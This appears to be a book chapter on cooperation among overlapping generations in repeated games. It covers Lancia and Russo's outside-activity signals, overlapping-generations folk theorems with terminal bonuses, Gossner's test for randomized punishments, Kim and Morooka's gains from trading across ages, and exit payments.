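In many organizations people see the results of joint work but not who contributed. Lancia and Russo (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation Through Strategic Self-Interested Actions*, adapt Cremer's organization, which has one young and one old member at a time, by making effort unobservable. Everyone sees only whether output is high or low, and low output may be bad luck. The old still shirk, so the problem is to keep the young working.

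The young would shirk if members ignored low output, but if members stopped cooperating every time it occurred, they would often punish bad luck. In the best equilibrium, members hold a public lottery after low output. With probability r they stop cooperating permanently, and otherwise they continue as before.

Let q be the probability of low output when the young member works, and p the higher probability when the young member shirks. Write G for the immediate gain from shirking and S for what a member loses in old age if the successor doesn't cooperate. Shirking raises the probability of a breakdown by (p − q)r, so the young work if

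δ(p − q)rS ≥ G.

The best choice of r is the lowest one that meets this condition, since every breakdown is a waste. Even then, bad luck costs each member an average of

δqrS = G / (p/q − 1).

The two-period version of the staggered prisoner's dilemma shows roughly how large this loss is, if we treat its payoffs as averages over good and bad luck. The gain from shirking is 1 and the stake in old age is 3. Suppose there is no discounting, and output is low 20 percent of the time when the young member works and 70 percent of the time when the member shirks. Then r has to be two thirds, and a career is worth 1.6 instead of 2. Even if nobody shirks, cooperation has a 13 percent chance of breaking down after each period, so it eventually ends, after seven or eight periods on average.

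Lancia and Russo's remedy relies on members' activities outside the organization. Some of these, such as training, benefit the member and also make work inside the organization easier. Others, such as consulting, take time and energy away from that work. In 1999, American academics spent an average of 43.7 hours a week on activities inside their institutions and 3.8 hours on activities outside them. Reporting rules can make outside activities visible even when the organization can't observe members' effort at work.

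The organization can then require members to train more, or consult less, than they would choose. Anyone who ignores the requirement is certain to lose the successor's cooperation, because the violation is unmistakable. Lancia and Russo describe compliance as a signal of willingness to cooperate. It doesn't reveal a naturally cooperative character, since all members have the same preferences. The extra training makes work easier, so members who complete it have less to gain by shirking.

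Suppose the extra training lowers a young member's payoff by 0.05 and reduces the gain from shirking from 1 to 0.7. The organization can then be more forgiving. The probability of a breakdown falls from 13 to about 9 percent per period, and a career is worth 1.67 instead of 1.6. Members are better off, even though each would rather skip the training.

Some distortion of this kind is always worthwhile in the model. A small move away from the preferred amount of training costs a member almost nothing, because at that amount the costs and benefits of a little more roughly cancel out. The gain from shirking, however, falls in direct proportion. How far to go depends on how well output reveals effort. Lancia and Russo suggest the cost function a² + 2mab + b² as a simple case, where a is effort at work, b is the outside activity, and m is negative for training and positive for consulting. If a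 is 1 for working and 0 for shirking, the best distortion of b is

|m| / (p/q − 1).

With the probabilities above, this is 0.4|m|. If low output were eleven times as likely after shirking as after working, it would be only 0.1|m|.

The scheme works even if newcomers know only how the organization has performed and what their immediate predecessor did outside it, rather than everyone's history of outside activities.

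Using an earlier version of the model, Lancia and Russo (2016) concluded in *Cooperation in Organizations through Self-Commitment Actions* that requiring a minimum amount of work inside the organization undermines voluntary cooperation, much as guaranteed pensions did in Rangel's model. The requirement increases output and reduces what a shirker can gain, but it also makes continued cooperation less valuable relative to a breakdown and weakens the incentive to distort outside activities.

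### Why incentives differ by age

Lancia and Russo also consider an organization with young, middle-aged and old members, in which all but the old are supposed to work. Low output doesn't reveal who shirked, so the same lottery has to deter both the young and the middle-aged from shirking, even though a breakdown may not matter equally to them.

Suppose each worker produces a benefit of 1 for each of the three members but gives up 2.4 to do so. With two people working, each worker nets 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, while the old member gets 2. A middle-aged member stands to lose the 2 that old age would bring. A young member must work another period first, so stands to lose only −0.4 + 2 = 1.6. The young also face more lotteries before they retire, which makes their reward less certain.

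Lancia and Russo therefore conclude that the young are always more tempted to shirk, and that the organization should distort their outside activities more, requiring the most training from the newest members and allowing more consulting as members become senior. They relate this to Shepsle and Barry Nalebuff's adaptation of Cremer's model, in which junior party members work for later rewards and the most senior enjoy the perks of office.

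But "always" is too strong. The proof relies on a working period being worth less to the worker than a period in which everyone shirks. If working lowers a member's payoff by 1.4 in the example instead of 2.4, a working period is worth 0.6. A young member then loses about 2.6 from a breakdown and a middle-aged member loses 2, so the middle-aged are more tempted to shirk. Dickson and Shepsle's distinction between less and more burdensome work applies here too. Newcomers need the stronger incentives when working leaves members worse off than if everyone shirked, while those about to stop working need them when it leaves members better off.

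## How the folk theorems reward and punish players who are about to leave

In the staggered prisoner's dilemma, members let a retiring colleague defect in the last period and keep cooperating afterwards. Many communities can't allow this, because a project may fail unless everybody works until they leave, or because someone close to retirement may have to punish a colleague even though doing so lowers their own payoff. The folk theorems for overlapping generations show that players with long careers can still keep almost any agreement that gives everyone more than the minmax payoff. Departing members keep to the agreement because they expect a *terminal bonus*, a run of periods with very high payoffs just before they leave, which the others withhold from anyone who has cheated.

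### The theorems and their conditions

Salant (1991), in *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*, extended the folk theorem to players with finite, overlapping careers, but Morooka credits Kandori's 1992 paper with the first version for any number of players. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, proved several stronger versions. Benoît and Krishna later derived a similar theorem from a general result about repeated games. The versions for any number of players differ mainly in their assumptions about the stage game and in whether they fix the players' lifespan or their patience first.

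| Theorem | Life and overlap | Patience | Stage game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori | Both long enough | No discounting, or δ close enough to 1 for the chosen lifespan | No condition on the variety of payoffs or the number of equilibria |
| Smith, non-uniform | Long enough, with one exit every T periods | Lifespan first, then δ close enough to 1 for that lifespan | Can hold even if all players have identical payoffs |
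| Smith, uniform | Any T above a threshold | Any δ above a threshold that does not depend on T | Payoff set of full dimension |
| Benoît and Krishna | Entry dates a fixed distance apart, then long lives | δ first, then a lifespan long enough for that δ | No condition on variety, but a higher minmax level for players with equivalent payoffs |

A payoff set has *full dimension* if the players' payoffs can vary independently. With three players, the feasible payoff combinations then fill a three-dimensional region instead of lying on a plane or a line.

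Kandori's proof leaves out discounting. Kim and Morooka report Kandori's remark that the result still holds with a little discounting because the punishments are strict. Players would be worse off if they cheated, not just no better off, so a small change in how they value the future does not change their choice.

### A bonus before each exit

Benoît and Krishna explain their construction with three players, here called Ida, Jack and Kate. They enter a few periods apart, spend most of their careers together, and leave in the order they came. Leo, Mia and Ned then replace them.

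Suppose that each player gets 2 per period when all three cooperate, and 0 in the ordinary equilibrium of the stage game, where nobody cooperates. Two players can also serve the third, who then gets 3 while the other two get −2 each. No player can get more than 3 in a period, even by departing from the plan.

Each career lasts T periods, and entries are four periods apart. The plan runs as follows, with payoffs per period:

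| Phase | Periods | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main phase | T − 12 | Ida 2 | Jack 2 | Kate 2 |
| Ida's bonus | 1 | Ida 3 | Jack −2 | Kate −2 |
| Buffer, then Ida leaves | 3 | Ida 0 | Jack 0 | Kate 0 |
| Jack's bonus | 2 | Leo −2 | Jack 3 | Kate −2 |
| Buffer, then Jack leaves | 2 | Leo 0 | Jack 0 | Kate 0 |
| Kate's bonus, then Kate leaves | 4 | Leo −2 | Mia −2 | Kate 3 |

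The cycle then starts again with Leo, Mia and Ned. If anyone deviates from the plan, all players play the ordinary equilibrium from then on and get 0.

The bonuses last one, two and four periods because each has to be long enough for its recipient to accept the losses from the earlier ones. In the last period of the main phase, Ida gets 2 by cooperating and at most 3 by cheating, so she can gain at most 1 by cheating. A single bonus period, worth 3 more than the ordinary equilibrium, is enough to deter her. During the bonus she already gets the highest payoff in the game, so she has no reason to cheat then either.

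Jack has to contribute to Ida's bonus. In that period he gets −2 if he contributes and might get 3 if he refuses, a gain of 5. One bonus period of his own, worth 3, would not be enough to make him contribute, but two, worth 6, are enough.

Kate serves Ida for one period and Jack for two, which brings her −6 in total. By refusing at the start she could get 3 and then nothing. Her bonus therefore has to be worth more than 9. Three periods would leave her exactly indifferent, so she gets four. In general, if the earlier bonuses last S periods in total, the next one needs k periods, where

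3k > 3 + 2S.

A fourth player would need six.

The buffers exist because the bonuses differ in length while the entry dates are evenly spaced. They need no enforcement, since everyone plays an equilibrium of the stage game during them.

That leaves the question of who pays for Kate's bonus. Ida and Jack have gone, so it falls to Leo and Mia, who are at the beginning of their careers and have the whole main phase to lose. Leo has the worst of it, because he also helps to pay for Jack's. If he follows the plan, his career is worth

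2 × (−2) + 4 × (−2) + 2(T − 12) + 3 = 2T − 33.

If he refuses in his first period, he gets at most 3, so he follows the plan if careers last at least 19 periods. Without a next cohort, Kate could expect no bonus, so she would not serve Jack. Jack would then have no reason to serve Ida, and the whole arrangement would fail.

A career in the second seat is worth 2T − 28 and one in the third 2T − 18. With careers of 100 periods, the three average payoffs per period are 1.67, 1.72 and 1.82. With careers of 1,000 periods, they are all between 1.96 and 1.99. The bonuses don't have to grow with career length, so the payoff lost per period to provide them becomes negligible as careers get longer. These figures leave out discounting, but every comparison is strict, so for a given career length the plan also works if δ is close enough to 1.

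The bonuses lengthen so quickly because the three players retire close together. In Morooka's construction, players retire far apart, so everyone who gives up payoff to provide a bonus still has at least one long overlap ahead, and a single bonus length is enough for all seats.

### Cheating earlier in a career

The threat of returning to the ordinary equilibrium deters only players who earn more under the agreement than they would in that equilibrium. The folk theorem also covers agreements under which some players earn less. Suppose the ordinary equilibrium gives everyone 1.5, the agreement gives Ida 1.2, and the others could hold any player to a minmax payoff of 0. If Ida cheats and the group returns to the ordinary equilibrium, her payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

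Benoît and Krishna deal with this in two stages. The other players first hold the offender to the minmax payoff for R periods. They then move to an outcome that is worse for the offender than the original agreement but treats the punishers better, for example one that gives the offender 1 per period and each of the others 2. Anyone who breaks off the punishment becomes the next offender, and the procedure starts again.

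The minmax stage must last R periods, long enough to deter even players who have already been through it. They are the hardest to deter because they now get only 1 per period and so have little left to lose. If they cheat again, they get at most 3 and then 0 for R periods, whereas behaving earns them a total of R + 1 over the same R + 1 periods. Deterring them requires R + 1 to exceed 3, so R must be at least 3.

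The punishers may suffer more than the offender. Suppose that holding Ida down gives Jack −2 in each of the three periods. With N periods of the main phase left, doing his duty is worth

3 × (−2) + 2(N − 3) = 2N − 12.

If he refuses, he gets at most 3, then three periods at 0, and then 1 per period as an offender himself:

3 + 3 × 0 + (N − 4) = N − 1.

Punishing Ida is better for Jack if N is at least 12. He needs that long to recover what the punishment cost him.

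There isn't enough time for this in the last stretch of the main phase, so the players rely on the terminal bonuses instead. If someone cheats during that stretch, the group plays the ordinary equilibrium for the rest of the main phase and cancels the good periods that would have followed. In the worst case, a player could gain 5 in each of twelve periods, so every player must have more than 60 to lose at the end.

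Each bonus period is now only 1.5 better than the ordinary equilibrium, so this would take more than 40 of them for Ida alone, and the others would need even more to make up for serving her. Benoît and Krishna need fewer bonus periods because they use them to protect a long stretch of ordinary cooperation, in which everyone gets 2 and nobody can gain more than 1 by cheating. Each period of this cooperation is 0.5 better than the ordinary equilibrium, so a stretch of 121 periods gives everyone more than 60 to lose. The threat of losing this stretch then protects whatever the players have agreed to do before it. The bonus only has to be large enough to stop cooperation from unravelling at the end, and the stretch provides the larger stakes needed earlier in the career.

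The required stake is also the same however long the main phase lasts. Kandori had made the same point with a finitely repeated game that ends in an extra payment that depends on how the players behaved. A fixed range of extra payments is enough for a game of any length. Gossner (1995), in *The Folk Theorem for Finitely Repeated Games with Mixed Strategies*, credits Kandori with introducing such games as a tool for studying overlapping generations. In an overlapping-generations game, the players who remain can provide the payment through their later behaviour, so no outsider has to.

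Kandori's theorem doesn't require a stage game with several equilibria, as a folk theorem for players who all retire together would. When players have successors, those who remain can reward a departing member by making sacrifices for a period, and they have reason to do so because they still have future payoffs to lose.

### Punishers who share the offender's interests

Punishers who have the same payoffs as the offender are hard to reward. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1992), in *Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a game from earlier work by Benoît and Krishna, in which two of the three players have identical payoffs. Let these two be Jack and Kate, and suppose for the moment that all three players stay forever. Ida chooses a row, Jack chooses left or right, and Kate chooses A or B. The table gives the payoff that Jack and Kate each receive:

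| | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ida and Kate can hold Jack to 0 by choosing bottom and A, and Ida and Jack can hold Kate to 0 by choosing middle and right. So Jack and Kate both have a minmax payoff of 0. But no equilibrium gives them, say, a quarter each, as one would expect from an ordinary folk theorem.

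To see why, suppose Ida chooses the three rows with probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃. Jack can get at least the smaller of 1 and 3r₁ + r₂ by choosing left. Kate can get at least the smaller of 1 and 2r₁ + r₃ by choosing B. Since 3r₁ + r₂ and 2r₁ + r₃ add up to 1 + 4r₁, at least one of them is a half or more. So either Jack or Kate can secure at least a half, whatever the plan for the current period.

If the worst equilibrium gave them less than a half on average, one of them could take a half now and expect no less than the worst equilibrium afterwards. That would be better than following the plan, so the plan would not be an equilibrium. Kate can't be persuaded to accept 0 while she punishes Jack, because any later reward for her would also reward him.

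The usual remedy is to assume that the payoff set has full dimension. Abreu and colleagues show that it is enough to assume a weaker condition, that no two players have *equivalent* payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if one is a rescaled version of the other, with the same ranking of all outcomes and lotteries. Three people dividing a fixed sum meet the weaker condition, although their payoffs lie on a plane and so lack full dimension. The group must be able to treat an offender worse than it treats each of the punishers, but it doesn't have to control everyone's payoff separately.

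Benoît and Krishna instead keep players with equivalent payoffs in the theorem and raise the minmax level. The new level is the lowest payoff the others can force on such players when any one of those players may respond. With this higher level the theorem holds, but it covers fewer payoffs.

Kandori's theorem needs none of this, because the players leave at different times. Suppose Jack cheats 20 periods before he retires, and Kate will stay for another 30 after that. Kate has the same payoffs as Jack, so holding his payoff down for his last 20 periods also lowers hers by 1 per period. After he retires, the group moves to an outcome that gives her 1 more per period than she would otherwise have had. Kate therefore loses 20 and then gains 30, while Jack only loses because he leaves before the reward begins.

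If the punisher leaves first, the group can reverse the order by rewarding the punisher before that exit and leaving part of the offender's punishment until afterwards. Morooka also delays punishment, in a construction with different payoff conditions. If a young player cheats shortly before the oldest member retires, the group plays the ordinary equilibrium until then and begins the next overlap with a stretch that is worse for the offender.

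Waiting for someone to leave takes time, so the players' patience matters more. This table gives the present value of Kate's sacrifice and of her reward:

| Punishment, then reward | δ | Value of sacrifice | Value of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 periods, then 30 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 periods, then 30 | 0.99 | 18.2 | 21.3 |
| 200 periods, then 300 | 0.99 | 86.6 | 12.7 |

With δ = 0.99, she is willing to punish Jack if she has to wait 20 periods for her reward. If every stage is ten times as long, she isn't, because the reward she gets once he leaves is too distant to make up for what she gives up by punishing him. This is why the non-uniform theorems fix the players' lifespan before their patience.

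In the uniform theorem, punishers receive their rewards while the offender is still there. This avoids the problem, but it requires the punishers' payoffs to differ from the offender's in the stage game. Abreu and colleagues show that non-equivalent payoffs are sufficient for this theorem as well. They strongly suspect, but do not prove, that the condition is also necessary.

### When punishment has to be unpredictable

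Sometimes the others can hold an offender to the minmax payoff only by choosing their actions at random. Suppose Jack is punishing Ida. Each of them picks heads or tails, and Ida gets 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. If Jack's choices are predictable, Ida can match them and get 1 every time, but if he tosses a fair coin, she gets 0 on average whatever she does.

But the others see only heads or tails, not the coin toss. If Jack likes heads better, he can choose it, and no single round would prove that he had not tossed a coin. Kandori and Smith proved their theorems for pure strategies, so their proofs cover random punishments only if players can observe one another's probabilities as well as the results.

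One solution is to make Jack indifferent between heads and tails. If heads is worth 1 more to him now, the group can lower his chance of a later reward whenever he plays heads. If that reward is worth 10, lowering the chance by ten percentage points cancels the advantage exactly, ignoring discounting. Jack then gains nothing by choosing a side instead of tossing the coin. Benoît and Krishna use this method to extend their general theorem to unobserved randomization, with a public lottery whose odds depend on what happened during the punishment.

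Gossner's solution is a statistical test. After a punishment phase, the players compare each punisher's choices with what the prescribed random behaviour should have produced. Counting heads isn't enough, because if Jack alternates heads and tails for 100 rounds, he gets exactly 50 of each, but Ida will notice the pattern and match him every time. The test therefore looks at his choices separately for each choice the others made. In the 50 rounds when Ida chose heads, a fair coin should have given Jack about 25 heads, but he had 50.

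Let n(x, y) be the number of rounds in which Jack chose x and Ida chose y, and n(y) the number in which Ida chose y. Over P rounds, Jack's score is

D = (1/P) Σ |n(x, y) − n(y)/2|,

where the sum runs over the four combinations of heads and tails. For the alternating sequence, each of the four terms is 25, so D = 1. A fair coin typically scores about 0.11 over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. Jack passes if his score is below a small threshold, and only those who pass receive a reward at the end.

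Gossner proves two facts about games in general that make the test work. If the phase is long enough, a player who randomizes as required will almost certainly pass, whatever the others do. And if all the punishers pass, the offender can't have done much better than the minmax payoff. In the coin game, Ida's average payoff can never be higher than Jack's score, so any sequence that passes has kept her payoff low, whether or not he really tossed a coin.

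Each punisher has a separate test, so one punisher's carelessness doesn't deprive the others of their reward. If someone cheats too close to the end for a full punishment phase, everyone receives a bad final payoff. This is crude, but the group has no time left to gather evidence about who punished properly.

Gossner first proved this for games of fixed length in which each player has two stage-game equilibria with different payoffs. In *Overlapping Generation Games with Mixed Strategies* (1996), he proved a folk theorem for overlapping generations in which only the realized choices are public. Here too, according to Morooka, the players who punished properly receive their reward at the end of their lives.

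If δ is fixed and careers become longer, the late reward is eventually worth almost nothing to a young punisher. Morooka has to choose δ first to reach payoffs outside the usual feasible set, which cohorts can obtain by trading early payoffs for late ones. That construction therefore can't use Gossner's test, and when players don't observe one another's probabilities, it relies on punishments that need no randomization.

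### Long careers, full records and bad equilibria

The careers these theorems require can be very long. In the three-player example, the plan becomes an equilibrium when careers last 19 periods, but the first seat's average payoff is then only 0.26. It rises to 1.18 with careers of 40 periods and reaches 1.95 only at 660. Whether such careers are realistic depends on how quickly people can respond to one another. A working life is about 40 periods if a period is a year, but about 2,000 if colleagues observe and react to each other every week.

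Benoît and Krishna make this precise for careers of fixed length in which players move more and more often. A player gains less from a single act of cheating because the others respond sooner, so even a small bonus can be enough to deter it. They note that a folk theorem for short-lived overlapping players follows in the same way. But moving more often doesn't help when a player faces a single large temptation, such as a chance to empty the organization's bank account.

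The players also need a complete public record. Leo and Mia are supposed to give Kate her bonus only if she served Ida and Jack. Leo wasn't there for Ida's bonus, and Mia wasn't there for Ida's or Jack's, so both have to rely on the record. Kandori's delayed rewards require a similar record, because players who never met an offender may have to reward someone for punishing that offender long ago.

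Even with perfect records, the theorems cover bad outcomes as well as good ones, including some that are worse than the ordinary equilibrium. In the version of the game where the ordinary equilibrium gives everyone 1.5 and the minmax payoff is 0, long-lived players can keep up a burdensome ritual indefinitely even if it leaves everyone with 0.5. Everyone would be better off if they all stopped, but the ritual continues because anyone who stops alone is punished, and anyone who refuses to punish is punished in turn.

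The cooperative equilibrium also requires all players to expect the same plan, including the length of each bonus. If Jack expects a two-period bonus but Leo, who has just arrived, believes that one period is customary, Leo will stop serving Jack after the first. The others can't distinguish this from cheating, so under the plan above, cooperation ends for good.

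## What cohorts gain by trading early payoffs for late ones

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, players who come and go can each average more than 2 if they discount the future enough, which two permanent players with the same discount factor can't do. In periods 6 to 10, Ben is new and Ann is in the second half of her career. They have the same discount factor δ, but period 6 counts in full for Ben because it is his first, while for Ann, judged from the day she joined, it counts for only δ⁵. If Ann gives something up for Ben in that period, she loses less than he gains under this discounting. Five periods later, Ben can do the same for Cara.

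### Favouring the young

Suppose that the newer player always defects and the older one always cooperates. Everyone then gets 3 per period in the first half of a career and −1 in the second half. Write D for δᵀ, where T is the length of an overlap, so that D is the weight of the second half relative to the first. A career is then worth an average of

(3 − D)/(1 + D)

per period. Compared with steady cooperation, a player gains 1 per period when young and loses 3 when old, so favouring the young is better if D is below 1/3. With D = 0.2, everyone gets about 2.33 instead of 2.

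D falls below a third only when careers are long or people are very impatient. If people value each year 6 percent less than the one before, overlaps must last at least 18 years and careers at least 36. At 3 percent, careers must last at least 74 years.

Under this custom, the two players together earn 2 in every period, whereas cooperation would bring 4. Without discounting, a player averages 1 per period over a career. Everyone prefers the custom on the day they join, but by mid-career they would all rather have had steady cooperation. The founder who is already old when the custom begins loses, since he gets −1 per period and was never favoured when young. In Samuelson's model, by contrast, the first old people received a windfall.

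### How far the feasible set expands

Kim and Morooka work out exactly which payoffs this trade makes possible under plans that give every occupant of a seat the same sequence of outcomes. For a given stage game, these payoffs depend on patience and overlap length only through D, so players with δ = 0.9 and overlaps of ten periods can get the same payoffs as players with δ = 0.81 and overlaps of five.

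The proof starts with a single overlap, say of two periods with δ = 0.9, and a plan that prescribes one outcome in the first period and another in the second. The players could instead draw lots at the start and keep the same outcome for both periods, choosing the first outcome with probability 1/1.9, or about 53 percent. Ann and Ben give the overlap as a whole different weights, but within it both value a payoff in the second period at 0.9 times the same payoff in the first, so the lottery is worth the same to each as the original plan. This works for an overlap of any length, but not across two overlaps, because the player who retires between them and the successor weigh them differently.

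It is therefore enough to consider plans that keep the same outcome throughout each overlap. The two-seat prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes and a cycle of two overlaps, so there are 16 such plans, however long the overlaps are. Every feasible combination is a mixture of these 16.

Kim and Morooka also prove that the feasible set shrinks as D rises. With two seats, any choice of weights for the seats has a plan with the highest weighted total. That plan is worth (y + Do)/(1 + D), where y is the weighted sum of the two seats' payoffs in youth and o is the corresponding sum in old age. In this plan y is at least as large as o, because otherwise the players could raise the total by swapping the outcomes of the two overlaps, which would exchange the payoffs of youth and old age. A lower D shifts weight towards y, so the same plan is worth at least as much as before. Since this is true for any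 weights, the feasible set can only grow as D falls.

For games with more seats, Kim and Morooka compare the outcomes chosen for different overlaps. Everyone who stays from one overlap to the next discounts by the same factor D, so only the newcomer's arrival can justify changing the outcome, and the change must favour the newcomer.

When D is close to 1, the feasible set is almost the same as for permanent players. As D approaches 0, the set approaches a box in which each player can get any payoff between the lowest and highest in the stage game, whatever the others get. Here the box runs from −1 to 3 for each seat. The set grows strictly as D falls, unless the stage game's set is already a box.

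So a gain is still possible when D is above a third, although the players can't share it equally. Suppose D is 0.5, newcomers in seat 1 exploit their older partners, and both players cooperate in the other overlap. Seat 1 then averages 2.67 and seat 2 averages 1. With permanent players, if one side averaged 1, the other could average at most 2.33.

Timing can give players different average payoffs even when their payoffs are identical in every period. Kim and Morooka consider a three-player game in which everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With D = 0.5, suppose the players coordinate only during the first overlap of each seat 1 player's career. The player in seat 1 then averages 0.57, the one in seat 3 averages 0.29, and the one in seat 2, who is about to retire during that overlap, averages 0.14.

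The rule that impatience enlarges the feasible set depends on treating all occupants of a seat alike. Otherwise, impatience can hurt a player whose payoff has to come late. In Kim and Morooka's counterexample, careers last two periods and only one of the two players can receive 1 in any period. If the first occupant of seat 1 receives it in both periods, the partner who joins halfway through can receive it only in the second period of their own career. That partner's discounted average payoff is 0.47 when δ = 0.9 and 0.33 when δ = 0.5.

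### What the old will agree to

Favouring the young in every period isn't self-enforcing. At the start of period 6, Ann faces five periods at −1. If she defects, she can get at least 0 in each of them whatever the punishment, so she defects however small D is. An agreement has to leave older players with at least the minmax payoff for the rest of their careers.

The young can still do well within that limit. If the older player lets the younger one exploit them in two periods out of three and both cooperate in the third, the older player averages 0 and the younger one 8/3. Morooka showed in *Equilibrium payoffs in two-player discounted OLG games* (2021) that sufficiently patient players with long enough careers can come as close as they like to any pair of payoffs in the box whose sides are each player's best individually rational payoff. In this game the players in both seats can get nearly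 8/3 at once, whereas a permanent player can get that much only if the other gets almost nothing.

The 2021 proof assumes public lotteries and observable mixed strategies. Morooka's later theorem covers any number of players and requires neither assumption when punishments are limited to pure actions. Instead of using a lottery, the players repeat a fixed cycle of actions whose average payoff is close to the target.

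No equilibrium that repeats from one generation to the next can go beyond the box. To see why in the two-seat case, let y and o be the values of a seat-2 player's payoffs in the first and second halves of a career, each discounted to the start of that half. An older player can always defect, so o is at least 0. A newcomer can defect for a lifetime, so y + Do is at least 0 as well. Ann's career covers the founder's last overlap and Ben's first, so by her weights the players in seat 2 receive

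o + Dy = (1 − D²)o + D(y + Do),

which is also at least 0. But no mixture of outcomes that leaves seat 2 with 0 or more gives Ann more than 8/3.

That ceiling applies when D is very small. With D = 0.2, both seats can get at most (8/3)/(1 + D), or about 2.22. Keeping the old from defecting therefore removes a third of the gain that favouring the young would have brought.

To keep old players cooperating near the end, Morooka adds a final bonus of fixed length, which hardly changes the average payoff over a long career. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bonus needs only one period, in which the departing player defects while the partner still cooperates.

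Here is a complete agreement of this kind. In odd-numbered periods of each overlap the younger player defects and the older one cooperates, and in even-numbered periods both cooperate. In the last period, which is odd-numbered, the roles reverse and the older player defects. Any breach leads to permanent mutual defection. With δ = 0.9, an older player who cooperates in the second-to-last period gets 2 and then 3, worth 4.7 together, against 3 for cheating. The younger player gives up 1 to provide the bonus and keeps an old age worth more than 3. This table compares the agreement with steady cooperation in which players defect only in their last period:

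| Length of overlap | D | Steady cooperation | Favouring the young in alternate periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 1.54 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 1.93 | 2.10 |
| 31 | 0.04 | 1.99 | 2.43 |

Both agreements are equilibria at all four lengths. With overlaps of 15 periods, favouring the young already gives everyone more than permanent players could each get from an equal split.

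Permanent players can make similar trades only if some are more patient than others. The more patient player then gives up payoffs early and collects them later. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) prove in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* that, for players with unequal discount factors, any payoff combination inside the smallest box around the pure-action payoffs is realizable. In an overlapping-generations game, equally patient players can make these trades because they differ in age, and every new arrival renews that difference.

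### Patience first or lifespan first

The folk theorems of 1992 omit these extra payoffs because they concern the ordinary feasible set. Kandori, and Smith in his non-uniform theorem, fix the lifespan and then let δ approach 1, so D also approaches 1 and the scope for trade disappears. With overlaps of 100 periods, D is 0.37 when δ is 0.99, 0.90 when δ is 0.999, and 0.99 when δ is 0.9999. Morooka fixes δ first and then lengthens careers. With δ at 0.99, D falls from 0.37 to less than 0.01 as overlaps grow from 100 periods to 500.

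Benoît and Krishna also fix players' patience before their lifespan, but their theorem yields only payoffs in the ordinary set. Their entry dates stay a fixed distance apart as lives lengthen, so members of a generation are almost the same age for most of their careers and, being patient, have little to gain by trading early payoffs for late ones.

If colleagues discount by 6 percent a year and overlap for 18 years, D is 0.33 whether they interact once a year or once a week. Interacting more often makes cheating easier to deter but doesn't change what they can gain from trading across ages. Neither limit describes such colleagues well, so Kim and Morooka's calculation for a fixed D is more informative.

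Greater patience can also shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs for overlapping generations, which never happens for permanent players with access to a public lottery. In an example by Kim and Morooka, careers last two periods, and the best agreement gives players 2 when young and 1 when old. A young player who cheats gets 3, then −1 as punishment when old. Keeping to the agreement therefore requires 2 + δ ≥ 3 − δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least 1/2. The average payoff over a career is (2 + δ)/(1 + δ), which falls from 1.67 at δ = 1/2 to 1.5 at δ = 1, so the best discount factor is 1/2. The old need no bonus in this game because their part of the agreement is their best reply.

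### Uneven overlaps and growing payoffs

Kim and Morooka extend their results to overlaps of different lengths by adding imaginary players, who have no choices to make, to divide the longer overlaps into equal pieces. All careers must still be equally long, so their model doesn't cover a community that mixes short and long careers.

Uneven overlaps can make a simple age rule very unfair. Suppose careers last four years, seat 2 changes hands one year after seat 1, and payoffs lose half their value each year. Someone in seat 1 is the newer player for one year and the older for three, while in seat 2 it is the reverse. If the newer player always defects and the older always cooperates, seat 1 averages 1.13 and seat 2 averages 2.73. (As before, the older players would refuse to go along with this, but the same imbalance affects milder versions.)

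Growth can reverse the direction of the trade. *Overlapping generations games with growing payoffs* (2021) connects trade across ages with pension schemes in a growing economy, and the prisoner's dilemma illustrates the link. If all payoffs are G times as large in each overlap as in the one before, the weight of old age relative to youth is GD instead of D. Favouring the young beats steady cooperation only if GD is below 1/3. If GD is above 3, it is better to favour the old, because a player then loses 3 per period when young but gains 1 per period when old, and payoffs in old age carry more than three times the weight.

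A custom of favouring the old is also much easier to enforce. Young players make their sacrifice while the reward is still ahead of them, and old players have no reason to cheat because they receive the highest payoff in the game. Seniority norms share this advantage, even though impatient members would prefer the easy years first.

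## Other ways to keep departing members honest

In period 10, Ann gains 1 by defecting and Ben loses 3, and nothing that happens afterwards can affect her. In the folk theorems, her colleagues solve this problem by giving her a terminal bonus through their own play, so they have to know what she did and make sacrifices for her. If something else cancelled her gain of 1, members with ten-period careers would average 2 instead of 1.8.

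### Payments on leaving

The simplest substitute is money, and Benoît and Krishna show how two partners can provide it themselves. Their prisoner's dilemma is harsher than the one used so far. Each partner gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −3, so defecting gains a player 3 whatever the partner does. Because the partners leave together after a known number of periods, they would ordinarily defect from the start.

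Before the first period, each partner deposits in a joint account an amount that will grow with interest to 4 by the end. With a discount factor of 0.95 and fifty periods, the deposit is about 0.29. The interest exactly offsets the discounting, so a partner who gets the 4 back loses nothing.

At the end the account holds 8. The partners simultaneously announce how to divide it, and they get the money only if their announcements match. If neither has cheated, both announce a split of 4 each. If one has cheated, both announce that the honest partner gets all 8. A partner who cheats in the last period therefore gains 3 and loses 4.

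The bank doesn't need to know who cheated, because it only compares two announcements. But a cheater gets nothing under the 8–0 split and nothing if the announcements differ, so the cheater loses nothing by refusing to confirm that split. If the cheater can convince the injured partner that the cheater will announce a 4–4 split, the partner does better to announce it too and take 4. The threat works only if both players expect the injured partner to insist on all 8, and if the bank really keeps the money when the announcements differ.

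An employer can make the payment instead. Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give to retiring employees may be such a bonus. A watch is worth little compared with a lifetime's wages, but it only has to outweigh what an employee could gain by cheating at the end. In the ten-round game from the first section, a bonus slightly above 1 is enough to protect earnings of 20, and in a thousand-round game the same bonus would protect 2,000.

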